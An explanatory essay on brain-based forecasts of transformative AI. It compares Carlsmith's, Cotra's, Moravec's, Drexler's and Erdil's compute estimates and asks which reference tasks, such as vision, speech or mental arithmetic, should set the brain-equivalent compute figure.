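# Which tasks should set brain-equivalent compute in transformative AI forecasts

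## How a brain-based forecast works and where the choice of task enters

A brain-based forecast predicts when artificial intelligence will reach human abilities by estimating how much computation the human brain performs and when machines with that much computation will be affordable. Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, the best-known early practitioners, compared their estimates for the brain with the falling price of computer hardware. Later versions predict the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy or society about as much as the industrial revolution did, and they count the cost of producing such a system as well as operating it. Every version needs an estimate of the brain's computation, and the right estimate depends on what the machine has to be able to do.

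Compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one arithmetic operation on two numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. Because the figures are so large, forecasters write them as powers of ten (1e15 is a 1 followed by fifteen zeros) and call each factor of ten an order of magnitude. For scale, a V100, a graphics chip that cost about $10,000 in 2020, performs up to 1e14 FLOP/s.

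Running compute is the FLOP/s needed to operate a finished system, and training compute is the total FLOP used to produce the system by learning. ResNet-152, which labels photographs, uses about 1e10 FLOP per picture, but its training took about 1e19, a billion times as much, according to Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* This gap is the modern form of an old objection to Moravec and Kurzweil, that a computer fast enough to run the brain's program does nothing useful until somebody has the program. In machine learning, getting the program takes training compute.

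### What the brain figure measures

Joseph Carlsmith wrote his report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that wanted to know when AI systems would be able to do what people do. He looked for a single number F such that F FLOP/s is enough to perform any task the human brain can perform. A task here is a specified relation between inputs and outputs. His examples include reading a description of a complex software problem and producing code that solves it within an hour, and reviewing a paper submitted to *Nature* within a week. Consciousness and other inner properties are not part of the task. F also does not have to cover a "superbrain" that combines the best human performance on every task. He also assumes that the machine has enough memory and moves data fast enough to keep its arithmetic units busy, which is often not true of real computers.

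Carlsmith tried four methods. The mechanistic method, to which he gives the most weight, counts the brain's signalling events, chiefly spikes (the electrical pulses that neurons send) arriving at synapses (the junctions between neurons). His shorter account, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), gives the brain roughly 1e14 to 1e15 synapses and has each neuron spiking perhaps 0.1 to 1 times per second, so between 1e13 and 1e15 spikes reach synapses every second. A simple model of what one spike does to the receiving neuron takes about 1 FLOP. Allowing up to 100 FLOP, in case the simple model leaves something out, gives a range of 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s. That range allows between 100 and 1,000,000 FLOP/s for each of the brain's 1e11 neurons, which covers fairly elaborate models of what makes a neuron fire. Carlsmith guesses that learning fits within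 the range too, and that the brain's other signals, such as slow-moving chemicals, add little compute even where they matter to performance.

The functional method takes the compute of a machine that does the job of one part of the brain, such as recognising images, and scales it up to the whole brain. The limit method uses the physical minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information. The brain runs on about 20 watts, and an ideal conventional computer could perform at most about 7e21 FLOP/s on that power. This is not quite a hard ceiling, because the brain need not work by operations that resemble FLOP. The communication method infers the brain's compute from how fast it moves information. Carlsmith reports two such estimates without vetting them, one of 1e14 FLOP/s or less and the other between 1e16 and 3e17 FLOP/s.

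Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 1e15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, given the right software, and he puts the chance that more than 1e21 FLOP/s is required at less than 10%. These are his own degrees of belief, formed after conversations with more than 30 experts who disagreed with one another. Carlsmith, whose training is in philosophy, warns that the experts he reached may lean towards low figures. Neuroscience also offers little to check the estimates against. Researchers have had a map of the connections between the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulation that behaves like the worm across a wide range of situations.

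The brain's computation shows that a certain compute budget is enough, but the smallest adequate budget could be far lower. This distinction matters more here than the exact exponent. Carlsmith explains it with an analogy. Suppose you want to build a brick bridge across the local river, and you know of only one bridge like it. You can count its bricks or, if it is made of steel, work out how many bricks would do the same job. You may end up confident that 100,000 bricks are enough, but you still wouldn't know the minimum, because you studied one example and derived no limits on the efficiency of bridge-building.

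How far the minimum computation for a task falls below the brain's may well differ from task to task. Paul Christiano, a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, told Carlsmith that he expected the brain to do at least some tasks with close to maximal efficiency while using most of its resources. If such tasks exist, a machine that has to do everything the brain does needs about as much computation as the brain, so the brain figure is close to the minimum. If the machine is allowed to skip them, the brain figure is a poor guide to the minimum. Carlsmith did not investigate the claim, and much of the disagreement about reference tasks (the tasks on which a forecaster compares brain and machine) depends on it.

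### From the brain figure to a date

Carlsmith's estimate fed a forecast by his colleague Ajeya Cotra. She told Filan (2021), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, that older hardware-based forecasts tended to put human-level AI between 2010 and 2030. She thought this was too early because those forecasts underestimated how hard it is to find the brain's program, even with a computer that could run it. Her model estimates what that search would require in four steps.

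Cotra (2020) begins with running compute in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. She centres her estimate for a transformative model on 1e16 FLOP per subjective second, ten times her central figure for the brain. (A subjective second is the time in which a model processes as much data as a person does in one second, which for reading is three or four words.) The factor of ten is the net result of two adjustments, which she explains in her interview with Filan. She starts from a "virtual human" who can do whatever a remote worker does, about as well and as cheaply. She thinks this would be sufficient for transformation but not quite necessary, so she takes off about one order of magnitude because the model can be less capable and do fewer things. She then adds about two because human designs tend to be worse than nature's. Eyes, for example, have better resolution than cameras and are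 smaller and cheaper to make. She grants that the comparison depends on the measure, since solar panels convert sunlight more efficiently than leaves do but cost far more to manufacture.

So the best-known forecast already includes a rough judgement about the choice of task, as part of a tenfold discount. The 1e16 figure also rests partly on a comparison of AI systems with animals of similar computational capacity, which shows how imprecise such judgements are. Cotra rated DeepMind's StarCraft-playing program about as impressive as a honeybee, and Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* asks in response, "Impressive at what?" Because a bee and a game-playing program have no task in common, the comparison has little content.

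The next step turns running compute into training compute using biological anchors, which are quantities taken from biology that guide the guess about how much training AI will need. Cotra uses six anchors. The medians and weights below follow the summary by Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI.

| Anchor | What guides the estimate of training compute | Median (FLOP) | Weight |
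|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 1e28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain-sized network; 1 to 1e3 subjective seconds per data point | 1e32 | 15% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same network; 1e3 to 1e6 subjective seconds | 3e34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same network; 1e6 to 1e9 subjective seconds | 1e37 | 20% |
| Genome | Brain-level running compute, with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 1e33 | 10% |
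| Evolution | The computation of all nervous systems since the first neurons | 1e41 | 10% |
| None of these | The requirement is higher than the anchors imply | – | 10% |

The neural-network anchors carry 65% of the weight. For them Cotra uses a formula:

Training FLOP = F × H × K·P^α

F is now her running compute per subjective second, about 1e16. P is the number of parameters, the numbers that a network adjusts as it learns; she puts it at about 3e14, a thirtieth of F. K·P^α is the number of data points needed to train a network of that size, with K and α estimated from theory and from existing networks. H is the effective horizon length, which is how much experience makes up one data point. For a model that guesses the next word of a text, one word is a data point. For a game-playing model, a data point may be a whole ten-minute game, because the result isn't known until the game ends.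 In the longest case, a data point is the years an animal lives before it reproduces or dies without reproducing.

The choice of task also affects H, the horizon length, which could range from one second to a billion seconds, or nine orders of magnitude. Cotra thinks that models trained on short horizons could automate, or make much more efficient, over 5% of the economically valuable work that people do. Her examples include customer service and routine coding. But a transformative model might need abilities that natural selection shaped over generations lasting years, in which case H could also be years long. Cotra calls the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty.

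The lifetime anchor is simple enough to derive in full. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, counts 1e14 synapses, each firing between 1 and 100 times per second, and treats each firing as roughly one operation. That gives 1e14 to 1e16 FLOP/s. Thirty years come to about 9.5e8 seconds, or 1e9 in round numbers. Hence:

(1e14 to 1e16 FLOP/s) × 1e9 s = 1e23 to 1e25 FLOP

Erdil's firing rates are higher than Carlsmith's, but the resulting ranges for the brain overlap. With the central figure of 1e15 FLOP/s, the product is 1e24, the number Cotra gave Filan.

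Some AI systems have already been trained with as much computation as the bare lifetime figure. Google's language model PaLM took about 2.5e24 FLOP to train, as Epoch AI noted in 2022, and did not transform the economy. Erdil concludes that the brain must have key advantages in its learning algorithms, since today's systems use at least as much computation as a brain and far more data. The lifetime figure is therefore a poor estimate of what 2020 methods required. Cotra's median for this anchor is about four orders of magnitude higher, partly because of the earlier comparison with nature and partly because such a low requirement would imply that somebody should have built transformative AI by now.

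The weights are the least well-supported part of the model. Cotra told Filan that she first gave every anchor equal weight and found that this hardly changed the median, although it did change the probability of arrival within five or ten years. She then gave less weight to the lifetime anchor, because machine-learning models had always taken longer than people to learn a task, and to the genome anchor, because nobody builds models that way. Most of the criticism she received was about these weights. Some readers thought a human lifetime of computation would be enough, while others thought it would take a rerun of evolution.

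Once the model has a distribution for training compute, it needs a date. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If S is the money a developer will spend in year t, D the FLOP that a dollar buys, and A the factor by which algorithms have improved since 2020, then

E(t) = S(t) × D(t) × A(t)

and transformative AI becomes affordable in the first year when E(t) reaches the requirement. Because the requirement is a spread of possible values, each year gets a probability, namely the share of the spread that lies below E(t). Cotra's inputs led her to a median of about 2050, a date that Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* no longer finds plausible.

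### Three rules for choosing the tasks

A forecaster can fix brain-equivalent compute (the FLOP/s taken as enough to match the brain on a stated set of tasks) by any of three rules:

- The every-task rule: the machine must match the brain on everything the brain can do. This is Carlsmith's "any task T".
- The efficient-task rule: compare brain and machine on the tasks that the brain does with little waste, for which seeing and moving are the usual candidates.
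- The economic rule: the machine must match the brain only on the tasks that would transform the economy. Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI*, a lay summary of Cotra's report, has a rule of this kind in mind when it speaks of AI that automates the work of advancing science and technology.

Comparing the rules requires a measure of waste. A task's overhead, k, is the computation the brain spends on it divided by the least that any known machine method needs for the same performance. If k is 1, the brain and the best machine method use the same amount of computation, and if k is 1,000, the machine uses a thousandth as much as the brain. The brain is more efficient when k is below 1.

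Now let F stand for the brain's running compute, and suppose for simplicity that the brain spends all of F on whatever it is doing. On a task with overhead k, the machine needs F/k. A machine that must handle a whole list of tasks, one at a time, has to be big enough for the most demanding of them, which is the one with the smallest overhead:

Requirement = F / (smallest k on the list)

The every-task rule covers all tasks, including whatever the brain does best. If Christiano is right, the smallest overhead among them is about 1, so the requirement is about F. The efficient-task rule also gives about F, because it counts only tasks with an overhead near 1. Under the economic rule, the requirement is F/k, where k is the smallest overhead among the tasks that would transform the economy. If F is 1e15 FLOP/s and k is 1,000, the requirement is 1e12 FLOP/s.

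Because that formula uses the smallest overhead on the economic list, a single task can set the requirement. Suppose the list holds twenty kinds of abstract reasoning with enormous overheads and one job that needs human-level eyesight. If the brain sees efficiently, that one job raises the requirement back to F. A forecaster who argues for the lower figure therefore has to show that the economy could be transformed without any such job, not just that brains are wasteful at some tasks.

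The simplification about F also affects the estimate. If a task uses only a share s of the brain's computation, the machine needs sF/k, and nobody knows s well for most tasks.

Training compute can fall by more than running compute. In Cotra's formula, P stays in fixed proportion to F, so dividing F by k divides training compute by k^(1+α). If α were 1, meaning that data needs grow in proportion to the number of parameters, an overhead of 100 would cut training compute by a factor of 10,000. For the lifetime anchor, training compute falls by a factor of k. Both results assume that training can find the method that needs less compute. A pocket calculator multiplies with vastly less computation than a person does, but it was designed rather than trained, so the overhead measured against it doesn't show how small a trained network could be.

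A forecaster can also count the same saving twice in two ways. First, Cotra's figure of 1e16 already includes a discount for a model that does fewer things than a person, so dividing it by an overhead partly repeats the discount. Second, the overhead depends on the best known method, which improves with time, and the A(t) term in effective compute already includes those improvements. To avoid this second error, a forecaster has to measure k with the methods of a fixed year, 2020 in Cotra's case, and count later progress only in A(t).

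## How one task is scaled up to the whole brain

The functional method comes down to one division. Suppose a machine needs M FLOP/s to do the work of some part of the brain as fast and as well as a person does, and suppose the work takes up a share s of the brain. Then

F = M / s

where F is again the running compute of the whole brain. If the machine needs 1e10 FLOP/s and the work takes up 1% of the brain, the whole brain comes to 1e12 FLOP/s. Nobody has to decide how many FLOP a spike is worth, which is the method's main attraction over counting synapses. M is fairly easy to establish, because engineers can count the operations their programs perform. The trouble is in s, and in the words "as well as a person does".

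### The retina

Hans Moravec applied the method to the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye and one of the best-understood circuits in the nervous system. About a million ganglion cells carry its output to the brain along the optic nerve. Each reports on a small patch of the image, mainly on edges and movement. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, puts the cost of detecting one edge or movement at about 100 computer instructions, going by robot vision programs that work on comparable video. The retina gets through roughly ten images a second, so:

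1e6 patches × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 1e9 instructions per second

The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. That makes s equal to 1e-5 and F equal to 1e14. (Moravec counted instructions rather than FLOP, but in estimates this rough the difference hardly matters.)

People stop telling separate frames apart at about ten images per second, though they can still notice flicker at up to about 50 flashes per second. The retina also has functions that Moravec's estimate leaves out. Carlsmith lists several that neuroscientists have found, such as anticipating the path of a moving object, signalling that an expected stimulus has failed to appear, and suppressing vision while the eyes jump from one point to another.

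The scaling factor depends on whether one compares the retina with the brain by size or by number of neurons. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec recalls that extrapolating by number of neurons gave 1e13 for the whole brain, a tenth of the figure he got from size. Both extrapolations started from 1e9 for the retina. He defended using size because retinal neurons are unusually small and tightly packed, so counting them overstates the retina's share of the brain. Anders Sandberg, a brain emulation researcher, replied that the tissues differ too much for their volumes to be comparable, and he preferred neuron counts. The retina's weight is also uncertain, as Carlsmith found one figure of 0.02 grams and another of 0.4 grams.

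Moravec's estimate allowed 1,000 instructions per second for each ganglion cell. Neuroscientists have since trained neural networks to predict the firing of these cells, and the two that Carlsmith examined need far more computation. Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019) used a three-layer network to predict how salamander cells respond to natural scenes. Its predictions correlated with the recordings at above 0.7, close to the limit of about 0.8 set by the retina's own variability. The network takes about 2e10 FLOP to predict one second of output from one cell. Most of that computation is in the first layer, which many cells can share, so Carlsmith divided the total among 2,500 cells and got about 1e7 FLOP/s per cell, or 1e13 FLOP/s for a retina with a million ganglion cells. Batty and colleagues (2017) worked with primate cells and captured about 80% of the variation that any model could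 explain. Their network takes about 1e5 FLOP for each step of 0.83 milliseconds, or 1e8 FLOP/s. Carlsmith was unsure how the computation would scale with more cells, so he counted the whole network for each cell, which gives 1e14 FLOP/s for the retina.

| Basis for scaling | Brain relative to retina | Brain, from Moravec's 1e9 | Brain, from the salamander network's 1e13 | Brain, from the primate network's 1e14 |
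|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass or volume | 4e3 to 1e5 | 4e12 to 1e14 | 4e16 to 1e18 | 4e17 to 1e19 |
| Neurons | 1e3 to 1e4 | 1e12 to 1e13 | 1e16 to 1e17 | 1e17 to 1e18 |
| Synapses | 1e5 to 1e6 | 1e14 to 1e15 | 1e18 to 1e19 | 1e19 to 1e20 |
| Energy use | 4e3 | 4e12 | 4e16 | 4e17 |

The results range from 1e12 to 1e20. The choice of scaling basis accounts for three of those eight orders of magnitude, and the choice of retina model accounts for the other five.

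Part of the gap between the models comes from a difference in the task. Moravec estimated the compute needed to detect edges and movement, while the newer networks reproduce the exact firing of particular cells, which may include much that doesn't matter for seeing. Carlsmith also doubts that the networks are close to as small as they could be. The salamander network uses 2e10 FLOP/s to process black-and-white images of 50 by 50 pixels. With about half that compute, an image classifier can identify what is in ten colour photographs of 224 by 224 pixels every second. If Moravec's figures for edges and movement are right, the functions he left out would have to require 10,000 to 100,000 times as much compute as the ones he included, which Carlsmith finds surprising. He treats the high figures as weak evidence that the brain needs more compute than the mechanistic method suggests.

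The high figures could still be too low. Researchers had tested the networks only on a narrow range of images, and the retina is probably less plastic than the rest of the brain and has sparser connections. But Moravec thought the retina might be computationally denser than average because vision is so important to survival, and several retina experts told Carlsmith they were fairly sympathetic to scaling up from the retina.

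### The visual cortex

The visual cortex is the part of the brain's outer layer that processes signals from the eyes. Carlsmith compares it with an image classifier, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. His classifier, EfficientNet-B2, has the right category among its top five guesses about 95% of the time, the same rate as one careful human annotator. It uses 1e9 FLOP per image, and people can recognise about ten images per second, so M is 1e10 FLOP/s.

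There is some evidence that image classifiers and the visual cortex work alike. Neurons in V1, an area that handles early visual processing, respond to lines and edges at particular angles, and so do units in the early layers of classifiers. Cadena and colleagues (2019) used a classifier's internal representations to predict the firing of V1 neurons in monkeys. Their predictions accounted for 51.6% of the explainable variation in firing, more than earlier models did.

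To get s, Carlsmith needs to know how much of the brain is involved. A 1995 estimate put about 3e8 neurons in human V1. More recent counts in chimpanzees suggest this could be too low by a factor of ten, so he uses 3e8 to 3e9, or 0.3% to 3% of the brain's neurons. He found no good count for the whole visual cortex, so he uses a rough estimate of 1% to 10%.

If classifying images took up all of V1 and nothing else, the formula would give 3e11 to 3e12 FLOP/s. Carlsmith's results are much higher, from 1e13 to 3e17, because two corrections push them up. V1 and its neighbours do much besides classifying images, so the true share is smaller than the whole region, and the classifier falls short of human vision, so matching a person would take a bigger machine. Write r for the region's share of the brain, p for the part of the region that does the task, and h for the factor by which human-level performance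 would raise the machine's compute. Then:

F = (M × h) / (r × p)

F is 1e13 if there is no correction for human level (h = 1), the visual cortex holds 10% of the brain's neurons, and 1% of the visual cortex works on classification (p = 1%). F is about 3e17 if h is 1,000 and the estimate instead uses V1, which holds 0.3% of the neurons, with p still at 1%. The neuron counts account for a factor of about 30 in the difference and h for a factor of 1,000, but nobody has measured h or p.

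It isn't clear that p exists. The formula works best if each piece of cortex has its own function, and several of the experts Carlsmith interviewed doubt that it does. In recordings from mouse V1, the animals' own movements predicted some of the activity, and the same neurons represented both the movements and the pictures. Another group found that mouse V1 responded differently to identical sights depending on where the mouse thought it was in a virtual corridor. Cadena and colleagues recorded from 307 monkey neurons and discarded nearly half, because the image explained less than 15% of the variation in their firing. In the neurons they kept, it explained about 28% on average. If a neuron has three functions at once and a forecaster counts all of it towards classification, s will be too large and F too small, even if the count of neurons in V1 is exact.

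"Human level" is also hard to define, because a forecaster who chooses vision as the reference task still has to choose which visual task. Classifiers lost 40 to 45% of their performance on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of ordinary objects designed to remove the biases of earlier test sets, although a later network recovered much of that loss. People can pick out "that one mug" from other mugs, and they know about 5,000 faces on average. But networks beat people by more than five percentage points in an experiment that showed images for only a fifth of a second, as long as the images resembled the ones used in training. Networks can also name many breeds of dog that most people can't. The vision scientist Kate Storrs told Carlsmith that naming the main object in an image is a tiny portion of what the visual system does, which includes making sense of the world as a three-dimensional space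 to move around in. So h might be close to 1 for labelling photographs but could be enormous for everything the visual system does.

Carlsmith takes these estimates as weak evidence that his mechanistic range of 1e13 to 1e17 isn't much too low.

### Speech and translation

Eric Drexler ran the same comparison on two further tasks in a 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford. His reference machine performs 1e15 FLOP/s and cost about $150,000 in 2017. For each task he worked out what fraction of this machine an AI system needs and what fraction of the brain a person needs, and compared the two. Dividing each system's compute by the brain fraction turns his figures into estimates of F:

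| Task | System | M (FLOP/s) | Assumed share of the brain | F (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying ten images per second | Google's Inception | 1e10 | 0.1% (1% of the visual cortex) | 1e13 |
| Transcribing speech as it is spoken | Baidu's Deep Speech 2 | 1e9 | 0.1% (10% of the relevant auditory and language cortex) | 1e12 |
| Translating one sentence per second | Google's neural translation system | 1e11 | 1% | 1e13 |

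By this estimate, the machine has 100 to 1,000 times the capacity of a brain. Drexler also cites Moravec's retina estimate, which implies about ten times the capacity. He concludes that the machine probably equals or exceeds the brain in raw computing capacity.

Drexler knows that the shares are guesses, but he argues that they can be bounded. The visual cortex takes up about 20% of the brain, and much of its activity is the kind of feature extraction that classifiers do. He thinks a share above 0.1 or below 0.001 would be hard to defend for the early stages of that work. Within those limits, an M of 1e10 implies 1e11 to 1e13 FLOP/s for the whole brain. For the brain to require 1e15 FLOP/s, transcribing speech would have to occupy a millionth of it, and Drexler finds it implausible that such tiny fractions would hold across many tasks.

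Drexler and Carlsmith disagree about the size of the visual cortex partly because Drexler measures it by tissue volume and Carlsmith by number of neurons. The cerebellum, which helps control movement, holds about 80% of the brain's neurons in about 10% of its mass. Any region of cortex therefore has a much smaller share of the brain's neurons than of its volume. The formula requires the region's share of the brain's computation, so it doesn't settle which measure is right.

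Another problem with the translation figure is that a person who translates a sentence understands it, while Google's system worked with a very limited representation of meaning. Drexler therefore assigns 1% of the brain's activity to vocabulary, syntax and idiom, leaving out broader understanding. He adds that this holds only to the extent that the two can be distinguished.

All of these systems are now old, and later ones are much larger. CoAtNet-7, an image classifier that Google researchers published in 2021, uses about 2.6e12 FLOP per image, or 2.6e13 FLOP/s at ten images per second. The largest version of Whisper, a speech recognition model that OpenAI released in 2022, uses roughly 6e10 FLOP/s to process sound. The part of the network that does this has about 6e8 parameters and handles 50 slices of audio per second, at 2 FLOP per parameter per slice. General-purpose models now do much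 of this work, but their developers seldom publish how much compute a single query uses, and most of that compute supports abilities unrelated to labelling pictures or transcribing speech.

If Drexler's share of 0.1% stays the same, CoAtNet-7 gives a brain estimate of 2.6e16 FLOP/s, and Whisper gives 6e13. The newer networks are bigger than those of 2014 because they are more accurate or handle more kinds of input, so a forecaster who uses the latest network without also raising the standard of performance will get an estimate that rises with each release. If the standard stays fixed, better algorithms lower M, and the estimate falls over time.

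### Mental multiplication

Now take a task from the other end of the range. Suppose a person needs 100 seconds to multiply two numbers of several digits in their head. A computer does the same useful work with one FLOP. To keep up with the person, a machine needs one FLOP every 100 seconds, so M is 0.01 FLOP/s. If 1% of the brain is at work on the problem, then:

F = 0.01 / 0.01 = 1 FLOP/s

On this estimate, the $10,000 graphics chip from 2020 has the computing power of 1e14 human brains.

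More favorable inputs still give a very low estimate. If a very fast mental calculator finishes the multiplication in one second, M rises to 1 FLOP/s. If multiplication also uses only a ten-thousandth of the brain, F rises to 1e4 FLOP/s, still eleven orders of magnitude below Carlsmith's central figure of 1e15.

M itself is correct, since 0.01 FLOP/s really is enough to multiply as fast as the person in the example. The mistake comes in dividing by s, because that step lets multiplication stand in for everything else the brain does. The overhead k makes this precise. Since M = sF/k,

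M / s = F / k

The functional method gives the brain's running compute, F, only if k is 1, meaning that the brain uses as much compute on the task as the machine does. If F is 1e15 FLOP/s, one per cent of the brain working for 100 seconds uses 1e15 FLOP on a multiplication that needs only one FLOP on the machine. The overhead k is then 1e15, and the method's estimate of 1 FLOP/s is too low by the same factor.

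The error from multiplication is easy to notice because the answer is absurd, but an overhead of 1,000 would be harder to notice because it would produce a plausible number. If Drexler is right that speech recognition takes 0.1% of the brain's compute, a brain running at 1e12 FLOP/s uses as much compute as Deep Speech 2 to transcribe speech, and one running at 1e15 FLOP/s uses 1,000 times as much. The comparison is consistent with both possibilities. The brain could therefore run at 1e15 FLOP/s without speech taking up only a millionth of it, as Drexler's argument about implausible shares supposes, because it could be inefficient at transcription. The mechanistic method provides some independent evidence, since it doesn't depend on any particular task. Drexler's speech figure lies below its range, and his vision and translation figures lie at the bottom of it.

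The estimate can also be too high. If engineers have written an inefficient program, M is larger than it needs to be, which inflates the estimate of the brain's compute. This may have happened with the retina networks. Averaging over many tasks doesn't help much, because adding tasks that the brain may do inefficiently, such as arithmetic, chess and algebra, would lower the average without revealing anything about the brain's compute.

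Someone who only wants a machine that multiplies can use M directly, without scaling. Scaling is for tasks that no machine can do yet, where M is unknown and a forecaster has to borrow the overhead from a task that machines can already do. A good reference task is therefore one whose overhead is close to that of the tasks machines can't do yet, or one where there is a separate reason to believe that k is about 1. Moravec had a reason to believe k was about 1 for edge detection. He thought that natural selection had refined the retina and programmers had refined their edge detectors, so both probably did the job with little waste. Nobody has a comparable reason for mental arithmetic.

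## Why the brain might be efficient at seeing and wasteful at reasoning

Moravec trusted the retina as a yardstick because natural selection had refined it for a very long time. The same reasoning suggests that the overhead k should be close to 1 for old skills and much larger for new ones. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, while people have been doing algebra for a few thousand at most. This rule is the main theoretical support for using seeing and moving as reference tasks, and it grew out of an observation about computers known as Moravec's paradox.

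### The paradox and the landscape

In the early 1970s, research groups at MIT and Stanford attached television cameras and robot arms to computers that already ran reasoning programs. Moravec (1991) recalls in *The Universal Robot* that the reasoning programs did about as well as college freshmen, and about as fast. The best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed completely. In *Mind Children* (1988), he wrote that computers could fairly easily reach adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility. According to the encyclopedia entry *Moravec's paradox*, Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, had described the same contrast in a 1983 history of the field, but called it a myth.

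*On logic and generative AI* (Gurevich and Blass, 2024) reprints a passage from *Mind Children* in which Moravec gives an evolutionary explanation. For about a billion years, the animals that survived were often those that most quickly turned inconclusive perceptions into correct actions, and the large sensory and motor parts of the human brain hold the results. Abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old. Moravec calls reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought" and says it works only because much older, mostly unconscious sensorimotor knowledge supports it. He thinks abstract thought isn't all that difficult in itself and only seems so because people haven't mastered it. His 1991 essay comes closer to a claim about overhead, saying that the parts of the brain that see and move are efficiently organised and the parts that reason are not. He estimated that an average computer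 of 1991 was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow areas such as chess, and a million times less capable at perceiving and moving.

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, illustrated this by comparing human competence to a landscape and computer performance to a rising flood. Arithmetic and rote memorisation are in the lowlands, theorem proving and chess are in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction are on the peaks. The flood had begun to cover the lowlands fifty years earlier and had reached the foothills by 1998. Moravec expected it to cover the peaks within another fifty years.

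Moravec's figures also imply overheads. He estimated that Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, ran at about 3e12 instructions per second when playing chess, a thirtieth of his 1e14 estimate for the brain. Since the two players were nearly equal, Kasparov's overhead would be about 30. Moravec found this plausible for Kasparov, though for hardly anyone else, and took it as support for the 1e14 figure. The support is weak because the overhead was calculated from that figure. A brain estimate ten times as high would have given an overhead of 300, which nobody could have ruled out either. For general-purpose calculation, he put a person below one instruction per second, which implies an overhead of more than 1e14.

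People are slow at arithmetic because they do it with neurons wired for other purposes. *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (Moravec, 2000) describes tens of billions of neurons in the vision and motor systems being used to process one digit a second. If the brain were rewired as 10 billion arithmetic circuits, each doing 100 calculations a second, it would do 1e12 calculations a second. Slowness at arithmetic is therefore little evidence of how well the brain would perform a kind of reasoning that suits its existing wiring.

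### Age is not enough

Erdil argues that age alone doesn't make a skill efficient, since basic communication is an old skill and yet computers communicate with each other far faster than people do. He argues that natural selection should have optimised a skill heavily only if the skill is old and getting better at it greatly improved an animal's chances of leaving descendants. Perception and movement meet both conditions. Communication doesn't meet the second, because being good at it brings little advantage among animals that are bad at it. The general reasoning that separates people from chimpanzees is too recent to meet the first. Selection is slow, and even antibiotic resistance, which is extremely valuable to bacteria in a laboratory dish, can take hundreds of generations to spread. At 25 years per generation, 100,000 years is only 4,000 human generations, which is enough for some useful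 changes but probably not for a thorough redesign.

Both conditions concern how long and how strongly selection acted, but neither shows that there was a better design to find, as Erdil acknowledges. If selection quickly reaches the best available design for a skill, another 100 million years adds nothing, and a recent skill could be as well optimised as an old one. Erdil takes AI's weak performance on some tasks as evidence, though not decisive evidence, that long optimisation does improve the design. That performance is particularly weak evidence about overhead, because machines may do badly at a task only because engineers haven't yet found a good method.

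Selection can also get stuck at a local optimum. In the vertebrate eye, light has to pass through layers of nerve cells before it reaches the light-sensitive cells. In the octopus eye, the light-sensitive cells are in front. Hundreds of millions of years of strong selection for sight haven't reversed the vertebrate design, presumably because the intermediate steps would have made vision worse.

A more serious problem for compute forecasts is that selection favours brains that need less food, take up less tissue, react fast enough and survive damage, rather than brains that use fewer FLOP. An animal gains nothing from a circuit that performs fewer operations on the same amount of food. Saving energy by spiking less does lower the compute estimate, because the mechanistic method converts spikes into FLOP. But neurons and chips use different amounts of energy per operation. A visual system could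 be as good as possible for its share of the brain's 20 watts and still use 100 times the operations of a well-written program, if each operation takes little enough energy in nerve tissue. Heavy selection therefore makes low overhead more likely for seeing and moving, but it gives no reason to expect k to be exactly 1, or even within a factor of ten of it.

### What the genome can hold

Erdil also argues that selection couldn't optimise the brain's connections one by one, because the genome is too small to list them. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, each of which can take four values and so holds two bits, for a total of about 750 megabytes. (Erdil gives 400, but the difference doesn't affect the argument.) The brain has 1e14 synapses, and storing their strengths at one byte each would take 100 terabytes, more than 100,000 times what the genome can hold. The genome has room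 for the brain's general layout, its learning rules and some instincts, and experience has to supply the rest. On this view, evolution is like designing a neural network and its training method, and the training happens within one lifetime.

Moravec made the same comparison in his 1998 paper, but his contrast with insects limits how far it applies. An insect has about 100,000 neurons and a genome of a few hundred million bits, which is enough to specify each connection. Insects see and fly, so genes can directly encode a small working sensorimotor system. They can also encode a large one if it is repetitive. The retina repeats similar circuits across a million patches of the image, and one short description could cover them all. The genome argument is therefore compatible with a visual system whose early stages are genetically specified and highly refined, and the case for low overhead is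 strongest for those stages.

For higher brain areas, the argument counts against the rule about old and new skills. If selection mainly improved a learning process, and people use that process for algebra as well as for recognising faces, then algebra benefits from that optimisation too, even though algebra is recent. Erdil would reply that the brain runs several algorithms and that only some of them are better than their AI counterparts. That may be right, but it makes the age of a skill less informative, because one would also have to know how much the skill depends on neural machinery used for nothing else. Neuroscientists disagree about that for most of the cortex.

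### Differences between people

Nobody can observe selection pressure over the past 500 million years, so Erdil proposes using variation between people as a proxy, since heavy selection should leave little variation. No one expects genes to make some people's metabolism ten times as efficient as others', but he thinks a tenfold genetic difference in productivity at mathematical research is quite possible. People judge a task's difficulty by the gap between the typical performer and the best, so they rank chess as harder than language and language as harder than controlling their muscles. He thinks the true order is the reverse. If the best person far outperforms the median person after equal training time, that would suggest that evolution has only weakly optimised the brain for the task and that the task will be automated early. He offers this as one signal among many.

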